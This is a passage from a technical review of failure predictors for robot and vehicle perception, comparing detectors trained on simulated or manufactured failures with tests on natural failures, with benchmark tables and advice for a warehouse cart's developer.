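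In the last column, scores on artificial weather were practically unrelated to scores on real unknown objects. A developer who tests a predictor only on corrupted images therefore learns almost nothing about how it will respond to such objects.

The competition also included a version of ObsNet. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) lists the scores of 18 methods on each set, out of 100. On painted-in objects, ObsNet scored 50.2 and SegFormer, an ordinary segmentation network, scored 41.7. On real objects, ObsNet scored 38.7 and SegFormer 60.5. The two scores measure different things, so this reversal may not be a failure to transfer. The painted-in score also counts errors on ordinary classes, which ObsNet ranks better than SegFormer does, while the real-object score counts only how well the confidence picks out the unknown object.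 The two entries also used different segmentation networks.

### From a simulated car to a physical one

Researchers in software testing have studied a related problem, in which a neural network steers a car directly from camera images and a monitor must predict when the car will leave the road. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early monitor of this kind. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The autoencoder trains only on normal driving, so it reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

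SelfOracle still performed well when predicting failures six seconds ahead. Its developers warn that this may be due to their simulated test tracks, on which the artificial disturbances grew steadily stronger. An alarm six seconds before a failure may have been a reaction to a disturbance already present. Real disturbances, such as low sun when a car leaves a tunnel, can appear suddenly.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) notes another weakness of SelfOracle, which ignores what happens inside the driving network. ThirdEye, a later monitor, derives its score from maps of the image regions that the driving network attends to. Both monitors learn without failures, so their results can't show whether training on manufactured failures works.

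In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella extended testing from a simulator to a physical vehicle, a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track. They also built a copy of the car and the track in a simulator. They trained two versions of each of three driving networks, one on simulated images and one on real images. All six versions drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

The team then corrupted the camera images while the car was driving, using 19 types of corruption at five severities. With three networks, this gave 285 settings, and the car drove one lap under each setting in both worlds. The table shows the number of laps on which the car left the track, even briefly.

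| Corruption | Settings | Failed in simulation | Failed on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| All | 285 | 197 | 206 |

The totals are close, but the simulator greatly understated the harm from changes in brightness and contrast. The physical car failed on 38 of 45 laps with such changes, but a predictor trained on the simulated laps would have learned that the car often handles them. Stocco and colleagues also graded each failure by how early it happened and whether the car recovered. The grade was the same for both cars in 165 settings, worse for the physical car in 76 and worse for the simulated car in 44.

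Adversarial attacks transferred differently, never doing more harm on the physical car than in simulation. One network, Chauffeur, failed in 8 of 12 attacks in simulation and in none on the physical car. This is a reason to be cautious about training on simulated attacks, although these attacks covered the whole image and were meant to steer the car, unlike the local ones used for ObsNet.

The study also tested whether the driving network's dropout uncertainty in simulation predicts failure in reality. The team measured this uncertainty in the simulator for each setting. Among the 86 settings in which the simulated car completed its lap without a failure, they flagged those with uncertainty above the median.

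| Network | Physical failures flagged | Physical successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 14 of 16 | 4 of 21 |
| Chauffeur | 6 of 8 | 9 of 22 |
| Epoch | 1 of 1 | 8 of 18 |
| Total | 21 of 25 | 21 of 61 |

Recall was 84% (95% confidence interval about 65% to 94%) and the false alarm rate was 34%. Flagging the same number of settings at random would have caught about half the failures, so uncertainty in simulation does help predict failures of the physical car. Most of the evidence comes from DAVE-2, which accounts for 16 of the 25 failures.

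But this method is for choosing which physical tests to run. It gives one answer for a whole lap, before the lap starts, and it wasn't trained on failures. The failures on the physical car were also artificial, because the same corruption program caused them in the simulator and on the car. A cart needs an alarm during the drive, based on its own camera. A threshold chosen in simulation would probably cause too many alarms, because uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car than in the simulator, even without corruption.

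Mixing real and simulated elements may narrow the gap. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that the SSIM with real camera images was 0.21 for pure simulation and 0.93 for mixed reality, where a physical vehicle drives among virtual elements. For the cart, this might mean drawing a virtual trolley into the live camera image while the cart drives through the real warehouse. The paper evaluated the driving system, and the effect on a failure predictor remains to be tested.

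The aircraft-taxiing monitor, which had the best recall of the simulator-trained predictors, has no physical test at all.

### Layer Feature Attention and real missed objects

Layer Feature Attention (LFA), a predictor that Keser and Knoll published in 2026, addresses the kind of failure that the cart's developer worries about, in which the detector misses an ordinary object. However, LFA was trained on real failures. Keser and Knoll trained a detector on driving images, froze it, and ran it on other images from the same dataset. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector left at least one labelled object without a matching box.

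The predictor averages the activations of each of the detector's four main layers over the image, giving one list of numbers per layer. A small network learns how heavily to weight each layer and outputs the probability that the detector missed an object. The table compares the predictor with a baseline that uses only the detector's confidence scores.

| Dataset | Detector | AUROC, confidence scores | AUROC, LFA |
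|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.716 |

On KITTI, LFA is clearly better than confidence. On BDD100K, which covers more varied weather, light and places, it improves AUROC by less than 0.02, though its advantage there is larger on the paper's other measures. With Faster R-CNN, LFA caught 97% of the frames with a missed object, and its F1 score was 0.81, which implies that about 69% of its alarms were correct. If two thirds of the frames contained a miss, a predictor that flagged every frame would have nearly the same F1 score, 0.80. The paper doesn't give the share of frames with a miss, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

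Keser and Knoll tested each version of LFA only on the dataset it was trained on, and they didn't report results by weather or time of day. The predictor relied most on the second layer on KITTI (an attention weight of 0.50) and on the third layer on BDD100K (0.67). Keser and Knoll rightly present this as useful adaptation to each dataset, but it also suggests that a predictor trained on one would be difficult to transfer to the other.

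A change of dataset can hurt a failure predictor's performance even when both datasets show ordinary street scenes. This happened with the segmentation predictor by Rahman and colleagues, which was also trained on real errors.

### Plain confidence in real bad weather

Every trained predictor has to outperform the confidence scores that the perception module already outputs. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how trustworthy those scores are by training five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and testing them on 3,134 ACDC photographs taken in real fog, rain or snow, or at night.

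They measure calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence in its boxes and the share of those boxes that are right. It stayed below 0.03 in all conditions for three YOLO detectors. For Faster R-CNN it was 0.20 in clear weather and between 0.24 and 0.28 in bad conditions, and for DETR it rose from 0.44 to between 0.53 and 0.58. The DETR figures may be weak evidence about the design, because this version was already a poor detector in clear weather.

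Calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector draws, so a low value doesn't show that confidence can serve as an alarm for missed objects. YOLOv8m found 54% of the people in clear weather and only 32% at night, yet its calibration error improved from 0.020 to 0.014.

Mahin and colleagues didn't test a failure predictor. They also give no recall, false alarm rate or AUROC for detecting errors, so their study doesn't provide a baseline for one.

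The BRAVO competition provides such figures for segmentation, where every pixel has a confidence and nothing can go missing in the same way. Each figure below is the share of an entry's wrong pixels that its confidence scores catch while wrongly flagging 5% of the correct ones, averaged over the real weather images and the four altered sets.

| Entry | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
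| DINOv2 (large) with a simple output layer | 0.923 | 62% |
| DINOv2 (giant) with a complex output stage | 0.879 | 36% |
| DeiT III (small) with a simple output layer | 0.892 | 46% |
| ObsNet | 0.878 | 37% |
| SegFormer | 0.772 | 28% |

Kerssies and colleagues adapted two general-purpose vision networks, DINOv2 and DeiT III, to street scenes. With a simple output layer, both did better than ObsNet, even though they used only the probability of the predicted class and no failure predictor. ObsNet was predicting the failures of a different segmentation network, so the table doesn't show whether it helped that network. But the table does suggest that a developer should try a better perception module before building a failure predictor for the old one.

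The complex output stage made DINOv2 slightly more accurate but much worse at ranking its own errors. Yet this version was the best of all the networks in the study at detecting unknown objects, with an AUROC of 0.988. A confidence score can therefore be excellent at detecting unknown objects but mediocre at detecting ordinary mistakes, which is another reason not to use the obstacle benchmarks in place of tests on missed trolleys.

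### The test that is still missing

There is less evidence for position tracking than for detection. Thomas and colleagues ran two trackers on real drives in rain and at dusk, but had no predictor of the trackers' errors. Daftry and colleagues flew a drone with a failure predictor trained on real depth errors. Neither study shows whether a predictor trained on simulated tracking failures would warn a robot before it loses track of its position.

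Data already exist for a direct test on detection in bad weather. *ACDC* (2021) includes a benchmark that scores confidence together with segmentation, separately for conditions such as rain, snow and night. A team could corrupt clear BDD100K images that one of Mahin and colleagues' detectors had not trained on, then train a predictor like LFA on the detector's misses. They could then run the predictor on the ACDC photographs and report its recall at a fixed false alarm rate within each condition.

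The result would be easy to interpret if the predictor were compared with two baselines, the detector's own confidence and the same predictor trained only on misses in uncorrupted images. If the corrupted images didn't raise recall in real fog above the second baseline, making them would have been wasted effort, however well the predictor did on artificial fog.

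## Tests on real failures in robot manipulation

Researchers have tested detectors on natural failures more often for robot arms than for driving. Most of the robot arm detectors take an instruction, such as "put the red cup on the plate", and a recording of the attempt, and judge whether the arm completed the task. They don't check whether a perception module's output was correct, and an arm can drop the cup even when that output was correct.

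These tests are still relevant to whether manufactured failures can teach a predictor to catch natural ones, because the training data come from simulators and altered recordings, the detectors work from ordinary camera images, and some test sets contain failures that nobody staged. Judging a finished attempt should be easier than predicting a missed trolley, because the outcome is often visible in the last image. That judgment can trigger a retry, but it comes too late to prevent a collision.

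### How developers make an arm fail

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) starts from successful runs in the RLBench simulator. Each run passes through several keyframes, the poses the gripper has to reach to complete the task. A program alters these keyframes in seven ways.

| Failure | What the program does |
|---|---|
| No grasp | Leaves out the command to close the gripper |
| Slip | Opens the gripper shortly after it has closed |
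| Wrong position | Shifts a keyframe |
| Wrong rotation | Turns a keyframe |
| Missing rotation | Stops the gripper from turning |
| Wrong order | Moves a cube to the drawer before opening the drawer, for example |
| Wrong object | Applies the movements meant for one object to another |

The program uses the simulator's success check to find alterations that make the task fail. Duan and colleagues ran the program on 79 tasks to produce 49,000 images with questions and answers about the failures. They used this data to train a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text.

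None of the seven alterations damages the camera image, but some have the same effect as a perception error. If a perception module estimates the cup's position two centimetres too far to the left, the gripper misses the cup just as it does when the program shifts the keyframe.

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) creates failures by pairing an unchanged recording with a different instruction. A run in which the arm lifts a blue block becomes a failure when the instruction is "lift the red block". The new instruction always belongs to the same category of task, such as lifting or pushing, so a model can't detect the failure from the type of movement alone. This also works on recordings of physical robots and takes almost no extra work. But it only produces failures in which the robot competently does the wrong thing, not dropped cups or missed grasps.

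*Guardian* combines both approaches. In RLBench, it makes the arm fail in four ways similar to those in the table. For real recordings from BridgeData V2, a public collection, it either changes the instruction or replaces the last image with the first, so that the arm seems to have achieved nothing. It does not generate new images of failed attempts because the team considered current image editors physically unreliable. Its 36,000 examples also include planning failures, in which a written plan is wrong before the arm moves.

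They also checked whether their data contained the right kinds of failure. They ran a policy, the program that controls the arm, on 92 simulated tasks and hand-labelled three of its failures on each task. The mix of failure types was similar to that in their data.

A newer approach gives altered robot actions to a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen next. In *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026), the alterations include leaving the gripper open and adding random noise to its position. Four automatic checks then screen the videos, and one of them tests whether the task failed.

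### Simulated failures alone and mixed with altered recordings

Guardian is an existing vision-language model, InternVL3-8B, trained further on these examples. It compares images from before and after each step of a task. Its developers trained versions on simulated failures, on altered recordings and on both, and tested them on two test sets they made themselves and three real benchmarks. The table shows accuracy, averaged over planning and execution failures where a test set has both.

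| Training data | Simulated test set | Altered recordings test set | RoboFail (real) | UR5-Fail (real) | RoboVQA (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated failures | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Altered real recordings | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Training on simulated failures alone raised accuracy in the simulator by 17 points but lowered the average over the three real benchmarks from 0.71 to 0.69. Training on altered recordings alone raised that average only to 0.72, while training on both raised it to 0.82.

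Some of that gain may come from having more data. The mixed training set has about 31,000 examples, 18,000 simulated and 13,000 from altered recordings, and Guardian's accuracy rises steadily with the amount of training data. But quantity alone doesn't explain why the 18,000 simulated examples didn't help on real images. A more likely reason for the gain is that a model trained on one source learns that source's peculiarities, and two very different sources share fewer of them.

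Duan and colleagues are more optimistic about simulation. They report that AHA, which learned about failures only from simulation, generalises well to real robots and beats the general-purpose model GPT-4o by more than 20% on average. *Guardian* reports a less favourable comparison on RoboFail's execution failures. It lists AHA's own published accuracy as 0.64, while the Guardian team measured 0.80 for GPT-4o. The two teams may have used different examples or prompts, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

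Grislain and colleagues also had trouble transferring from simulation. They adapted a vision-language model to simulated runs, attached small classifiers to its inner layers, and trained the classifiers on simulated runs, real runs or both. The real test set had 276 recordings, half of them with the wrong instruction, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Training data for the classifiers | Accuracy, one camera | Accuracy, two cameras |
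|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Simulated | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Simulated and real | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Real | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The simulation-trained version also had a recall of 0.29 with one camera and 0.32 with two. By the paper's definitions, recall is the share of correct runs that the detector accepted, so it would have raised false alarms on about 70% of them. Elsewhere the paper describes the problem as missed failures, but on either reading the detector is too unreliable to use.

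In the I-FailSense test, adding simulated data to real data made the result worse, whereas it helped Guardian. The difference may come from the tests. Grislain and colleagues took their real training and test recordings from the same collection, so the real data already matched the test closely and adding simulated data could only weaken that match. Guardian's three real benchmarks come from neither of its training sources, which makes varied training data more useful. The "failures" in both versions of the I-FailSense test were good runs paired with the wrong instruction, not natural failures.

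The best evidence that Guardian helps in practice comes from tests on a physical robot arm. The arm put food in a box, arranged fruit and stacked cups while Guardian checked every plan and every step, with up to three retries. Its developers ran 60 trials under normal conditions and 60 in which a person moved or swapped objects during the task.

| Checker | Successes, normal conditions | Successes, with interference |
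|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Original model | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Under normal conditions, the original model did more harm than good, presumably because it interrupted steps that had gone well. Guardian helped in both conditions. These trials don't give a recall or false alarm rate, but the failures under normal conditions occurred naturally. Guardian's gain over the original model came from training on manufactured failures.

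### FailBench

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) built a much broader test, *FailBench*, from 2,197 attempts by robot arms. The attempts come from 14 public sources, 12 of them real and 2 simulated. They kept the sources' original labels, but inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced the wrong or ambiguous examples they found. The benchmark covers only execution failures.

They put the share of natural failures at 75%, but their list of sources gives 848 of 1,176, or 72%. Of these, 300 happened in simulators and 211 happened while a person was steering the arm. That leaves 337 natural failures of physical robots running on their own, which is still a large number for this field.

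Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, was the best of 13 detectors but reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. Five of the 13 are specialised failure detectors. Navasardyan and colleagues compared each of these with the model it was built from, using the same prompts and inputs.

| Specialised detector | Original model | Balanced accuracy, detector | Balanced accuracy, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
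| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Each of the five scored below the model it was built from. The difference is negligible for Guardian and for FailSense, which is the version of I-FailSense trained in simulation. But two of the test sets, UR5-Fail and the altered BridgeData V2 recordings, come from Guardian's developers. Without those two sets, Guardian scored 0.596 and its original model scored 0.639.

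Detectors did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, and poorly when the outcome depended on contact. On a set of assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, no detector scored above 0.60. Staged or altered failures may be easier to detect than natural ones. Averaged over all 13 detectors, balanced accuracy was about 0.60 on the six real sources of natural failures and 0.65 on the four sources of staged or altered ones, although the two groups also contain different tasks.

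Cropping the video helped more than specialised training did. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the region that would show whether the attempt had worked, then judge the video cropped to that region. This required no failure data and raised the model's balanced accuracy modestly, from 0.773 to 0.797.

### A published score that rewards constant alarms

RoboFAC-7B's developers reported an accuracy of 80.6% on real recordings, but the model scored close to chance in FailBench. The difference between the two scores comes almost entirely from the mix of failures and successes in the test data.

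FailBench includes 30 failures and 30 successes from RoboFAC's own real recordings. The detector flagged all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (30/30 + 2/30) / 2 = 0.53.

The original test set contains 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same behaviour, the detector's plain accuracy on that set would be

(960/1,204) × (30/30) + (244/1,204) × (2/30) ≈ 0.81

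This almost exactly matches the published figure. A program that always answered "failure" would score 0.80 on the same set and 0.89 on the test set published with ViFailback, which has 445 failures and 55 successes.

One of I-FailSense's main results has a similar weakness. Grislain and colleagues report that the detector caught 89% of the failures in a rebuilt version of AHA's test set, compared with 70% for the larger AHA model. That test set contains 400 failures and no successes, so it can't be used to measure how often the detector raises false alarms. On FailBench, which includes both successes and failures, the detector did no better than guessing.

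### Why Guardian does well in one test and poorly in the other

Guardian scored about 11 points higher than its original model on its developers' benchmarks but no higher on FailBench. One difference is that the developers' figures include planning failures. These make up half of the score on UR5-Fail, and the developers created them with the same method as the training examples. RoboFail has only 30 planning examples, so each one changes the average by 1.7 points.

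Part of the gain came from execution failures, which in UR5-Fail are natural because they happened while a policy was controlling a real arm. On these alone, Navasardyan and colleagues measured 0.742 for Guardian and 0.578 for the original model. Training on manufactured failures therefore clearly helped with natural ones in at least one setting.

The setting favoured Guardian, though, because its developers recorded UR5-Fail in their own laboratory and in Guardian's input format. The next table groups Guardian's FailBench scores by how the failures arose.

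| Test sets | Number of sets | Guardian | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Guardian's developers | 2 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Natural failures of physical arms | 5 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Natural failures in simulators | 2 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Staged or altered failures | 3 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Origin undocumented | 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

On datasets other than its developers' own, Guardian did better than the original model on manufactured failures and worse on natural ones, as would be expected if it had learned to recognise how people manufacture failures. The evidence is weak because the advantage on manufactured failures comes mostly from one set of 60 attempts. The loss on natural failures is more consistent. One of the five sets contains only 13 successes, but without it Guardian still scores lower than the original model, at 0.54 compared with 0.61.

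The format of the recordings could produce much the same result. Guardian learned from images taken just before and just after a step. In FailBench, only the two sets from Guardian's developers consist of such images, and the other 12 contain video. Guardian's developers measured an accuracy of 86% on 153 execution examples from RoboFail, using images from before and after each step. FailBench includes 30 complete videos from the same collection, all failures, but Guardian caught only 30% of those. The comparison isn't exact, because a whole kitchen task is harder to judge than one step. Cutting FailBench's videos into steps and giving Guardian the first and last image of each would help separate the effect of the format from that of natural failures.

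As with the corruption shortcut, a predictor can learn to detect traces of how the failures were constructed instead of the failures themselves. Guardian creates examples without progress by replacing the last image with the first, so the two images are identical. In a real attempt that achieves nothing, the arm still moves and the camera noise changes, so the images differ. Guardian detected 96% of the examples without progress but 61% of those in which an object ended up in the wrong place or state. This gap doesn't prove that Guardian relies on identical images, because a missing movement is easy to see anyway. Adding pairs of images from real attempts that achieved nothing would test whether it does.

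*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) avoids creating failures by editing labels, because a detector would then learn the editing rule. It still found a misleading cue in its simulated data. Successes and failures differed partly by velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which a noiseless simulator records perfectly but a real robot's sensors would not. Adding realistic sensor noise might remove such a cue, but relabelling every run correctly wouldn't.

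Guardian's remaining mistakes were mostly perceptual. Its developers read 300 of its written explanations and traced each wrong answer to the first step that went wrong. Depending on the benchmark, between 68% and 93% of the wrong answers began with an incorrect description of the images. Training on more kinds of manufactured failure may not help much if the model can't detect whether the gripper is holding a cup.

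### Copying real failures into new scenes

A developer who has a few real failures can use them to generate videos of more failures. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) combines the arm's movements from a recorded failure with the opening scene of a successful run, and a world model generates a video of the result. For example, the movements from a run in which the arm dropped a reel beside a bin can produce a video of a different reel falling onto the table.

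The same movement doesn't always cause a failure in the new scene, so the team labeled each video by what happens in it. From 108 candidate clips, they selected 75 that show failures. Of these, 69 show the intended failure and 6 show a different one.

They trained one detector on 66 real runs and another on the same runs plus the 75 generated clips. They tested both on 74 real runs from a separate recording session. Of these, 41 had no failures, and the other 33 had 36 failures in total.

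| Training data | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real runs | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real runs and generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

This study is closer than most to what the cart's developer needs to know, because it compares a detector trained on real data alone with one trained on real data plus manufactured failures, and tests both on real failures. The result is encouraging but small. If the two detectors' results were independent, a difference of five or more failures in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. Training and testing also used the same robot and task, and the paper doesn't say whether the real failures were natural or staged.

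The generated clips add new scenes but hardly any new kinds of failure. If none of the 66 runs shows two reels sticking together, copying the movements from those runs is unlikely to produce a clip that does.

### Raising the alarm while the arm is moving

A few detectors work during the attempt, as the cart's predictor must. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for robots that carry out several skills in a row, such as opening a drawer and then placing a bowl. A small network estimates from the camera image how far the current skill has progressed, and the detector raises an alarm when the estimate stops rising. The network learned from simulated runs, including some in which the robot got stuck.

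In simulation, the monitor caught 95% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 7%, and its AUROC was 0.90. Wagh and colleagues also tested it on a physical arm, with 15 trials of each of three sequences, and it caught half of the failures with a false alarm rate of 26%. Its AUROC on the arm was 0.63 on new runs with familiar objects (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.79) and 0.67 with unfamiliar objects (0.51 to 0.83). Wagh and colleagues conclude that, with only 45 trials, neither result can be distinguished from chance, although the second interval just excludes 0.5.

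The paper describes the monitor as unchanged from simulation, but it also mentions fitting the network to runs with the same objects that it later scored, and corrects for this by leaving out one run or one sequence at a time. The network had therefore probably seen some real runs, which would make the result even weaker evidence for transfer from simulation. The alarm rule had also changed. On the real arm, the monitor raised an alarm if progress stayed below 0.45 until a deadline partway through the skill.

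Wagh and colleagues blame the camera position. A failed grasp or a dropped object is often hidden from an external camera, and the arm may complete the movement as if it were still holding the object. They suggest adding a camera on the wrist and sensors in the gripper. They didn't record the gripper's opening width in these trials, so they couldn't check how much that measurement would have helped.

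*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's internal activations instead. It builds on SAFE, an earlier method in which a small network uses the activations to estimate, at every moment, the risk that the run will fail. SAFE becomes less reliable when the robot meets clutter, new objects or differently worded instructions.

SAFECAST therefore adds contrast sets, runs with a small change that leaves the goal the same. The researchers might put a soft toy next to the cube the robot must pick up, or replace "pick up" with "grab" in the instruction. They then run the policy again and label the run by its actual outcome. Some of the changed runs succeed and others fail, which guards against shortcuts just as keeping successes among the corrupted images does.

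The researchers tested SAFECAST on a physical arm with two policies, π0 and π0-FAST, in scenes with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They arranged the scenes but did not stage the failures. The table shows the F1 score averaged over nine alarm thresholds.

| Method | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "failure" | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Contrast sets in training only | 0.58 | 0.81 |
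| Contrast sets in training and calibration | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The contrast sets improved on SAFE with both policies. But with π0, no version scored as high as a program that always predicts failure, at any threshold tested. That program scores well because more than half of the test runs failed, and it would be useless on a robot that usually succeeds. The paper's AUROC figures don't resolve this, because they cover only the part of the curve that the thresholds reached. On that scale, always predicting failure scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5.

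Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained the risk network entirely in simulation and used real runs only to set the alarm thresholds. Averaged over a wider range of thresholds, this version had an F1 score of 0.52 on the physical arm, compared with 0.48 for a version that used only real runs. The simulation-trained version probably did better because it had more training data, with 539 simulated runs for π0 compared with 76 on the physical arm. Both versions scored below the 0.73 for constant alarms.

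When the researchers pooled all the visual and language changes they had devised, the predictor generally did worse in simulation than with only added objects and reworded instructions. For the cart, a contrast set might be repeated drives down the same aisle with a harmless box added or one lamp switched off. The developer should add each kind of change separately and keep it only if the predictor improves on real drives it hasn't trained on.

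## Using real failures to retrain, set the alarm threshold and accept the predictor

Suppose the company that runs the warehouse cart has collected 30 separate natural failures in each of five warehouses, 150 in all. At the rate assumed at the start, about 50 separate events in 278 hours, that takes more than 800 hours of driving. The developer can use these failures to retrain the predictor, set its alarm threshold and test the result. Each failure should be used for only one of these purposes, because a predictor usually does better on failures that were used to retrain it or set its threshold.

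### Dividing a small stock of real failures

| Use | Warehouses | Separate failures |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2 | 60 |
| Setting the threshold | 1 | 30 |
| Final test | 2 | 60 |

The developer should first set aside real failures for the test, because manufactured failures can make up for a shortage of real ones in training but not in the test.

The split has to keep all the data from each event together, and all the data from each warehouse. Otherwise the test would include trolleys, walls and lamps that the predictor saw in training, and the score would be a poor guide to how well it works in the next customer's building. Even two test warehouses are few, because if one warehouse in five has lighting that makes the predictor fail, there is a 64% chance that neither test warehouse has such lighting.

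Like the incident log, the stock of real failures contains only those that somebody noticed. If every failure in the test set comes from an emergency stop, the test measures recall only for failures that cause emergency stops. A person can find other failures by checking random stretches of the recordings, including uneventful ones.

For retraining, the developer should combine the real failures with the manufactured ones, as Guardian gained much more from two sources of failures than from either alone. At about 20 frames each, the 60 real failures supply only 1,200 frames, which would have little effect on training alongside 20,000 manufactured frames. They therefore need extra weight, but not so much that the predictor memorises them. The developer can choose the weight by training on one of the two retraining warehouses and checking on the other, without using the remaining three.

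### Errors that the robot labels itself

A robot can collect far more than 150 examples if small errors count as well as outright failures. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, by Rabiee and Biswas, describes two ways for a robot to label its own perception errors during normal operation.

One way to find real failures is to compare the perception module's output with measurements from a better sensor, as Daftry and colleagues did on their drone. Only a few robots in a fleet need this sensor. For example, most might estimate depth with stereo cameras while a few also have an expensive laser scanner. The reference can also come from a program that is too slow to run on the robot, such as one that builds a detailed 3D reconstruction from the recordings overnight.

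The other way is to compare an early estimate with a later one. A robot's estimate of an object usually improves after it has seen the object from several positions, so it can treat the later estimate as the truth and measure the earlier one's error. If the cart's detector first finds a trolley at 3 metres, and the trolley hasn't moved, the detector must have missed it at 6 metres. The recording then supplies a labelled failure without human work.

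Rabiee and Biswas use such labels to predict how large the error will be, so a depth error of 10 centimetres is useful training data even if it is harmless. They applied the method to stereo depth and position tracking, and report that it predicted errors accurately on real robots and significantly reduced the robots' errors in estimating their surroundings and position. The labels also come from where the robot works, so there is no sim-to-real gap.

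Both kinds of label have gaps, though. If the detector never finds the grey trolley, later estimates won't reveal the miss. A laser scanner would, but laser scanners have trouble with glass, so the cart's glass doors might go unlabelled. And a predictor trained mainly on small errors will recognise large ones only if they have similar causes.

The labels also become outdated whenever the developer retrains the perception module, so the predictor needs retraining too. Rabiee and Biswas expect that after a small update, the existing predictor will need only some further training. That seems reasonable, but the developer still has to repeat the final test, because even a small update can change which trolleys the detector misses.

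### Learning from recorded takeovers

Test drives of automated cars also supply real failures. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) uses 2,549 disengagements from six months of BMW test drives near Munich. In a disengagement, the car returns control to the human because either an automatic safety check failed or the safety driver stepped in. Each disengagement labels a failure at no extra cost, since a safety driver has to be in the car anyway.

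Kuhn took the 10 seconds before each disengagement as a failure and an equal number of random 10-second stretches of normal driving as successes. Separate networks learned from three kinds of input:

- the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turn;
- the path the car planned to drive;
- images from the front camera, reduced to the differences between frames one second apart.

Each network looked at three seconds of data at a time. A combined version averaged their three failure probabilities.

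| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned path | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The combined version caught more than 86% of the failures seven seconds before the disengagement, with a false alarm rate below 15%. That is a long warning, and the failures happened in real traffic. But the successes were random stretches of normal driving, so a false alarm rate near 15% would mean an alarm during roughly a seventh of an uneventful trip. All the drives took place around one city.

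A predictor trained on real failures can still learn shortcuts. The cars drove more slowly before disengagements, and the network that used only the vehicle's state seems to have learned to associate slow driving with failure. In normal driving, the stretches it wrongly flagged averaged about half the speed of those it judged correctly. It also tended to miss failures that happened at higher speeds. Choosing successes from the same junctions as the failures, at similar speeds, would probably have made this shortcut less useful.

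Disengagements also have causes other than perception errors. A planner that waits too long at a left turn can cause one even if the vision system detected everything. The cart's developer would have to look through the takeovers and pick out those in which the detector was wrong.

### Correcting the scores for the base rate

Half of Kuhn's training examples were failures, and the weighting recommended earlier to counter the corruption shortcut also makes failures count for half of the training data. If the robot rarely fails, the developer has to correct the scores of a predictor trained this way before using them.

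The correction uses odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. Let s be the predictor's score, q the share of failures in the training set after any weighting, and π the base rate in operation. The corrected score s′ follows from

s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) · (1 − q)/q · π/(1 − π)

For example, a predictor trained on equal numbers of failures and successes might give a frame a score of 0.9, on a robot that fails on one frame in 1,000. The score's odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9, the training factor is 1, and the last factor is 1/999. Multiplying the three gives corrected odds of 9/999, or about 0.009. Odds this low are nearly equal to the probability, so the frame has less than a 1% chance of being a failure, although its score suggested 90%.

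The correction doesn't change the ranking of the frames by score, so AUROC stays the same. It matters when the developer treats the score as a probability, for instance to weigh the consequences of stopping against those of a collision.

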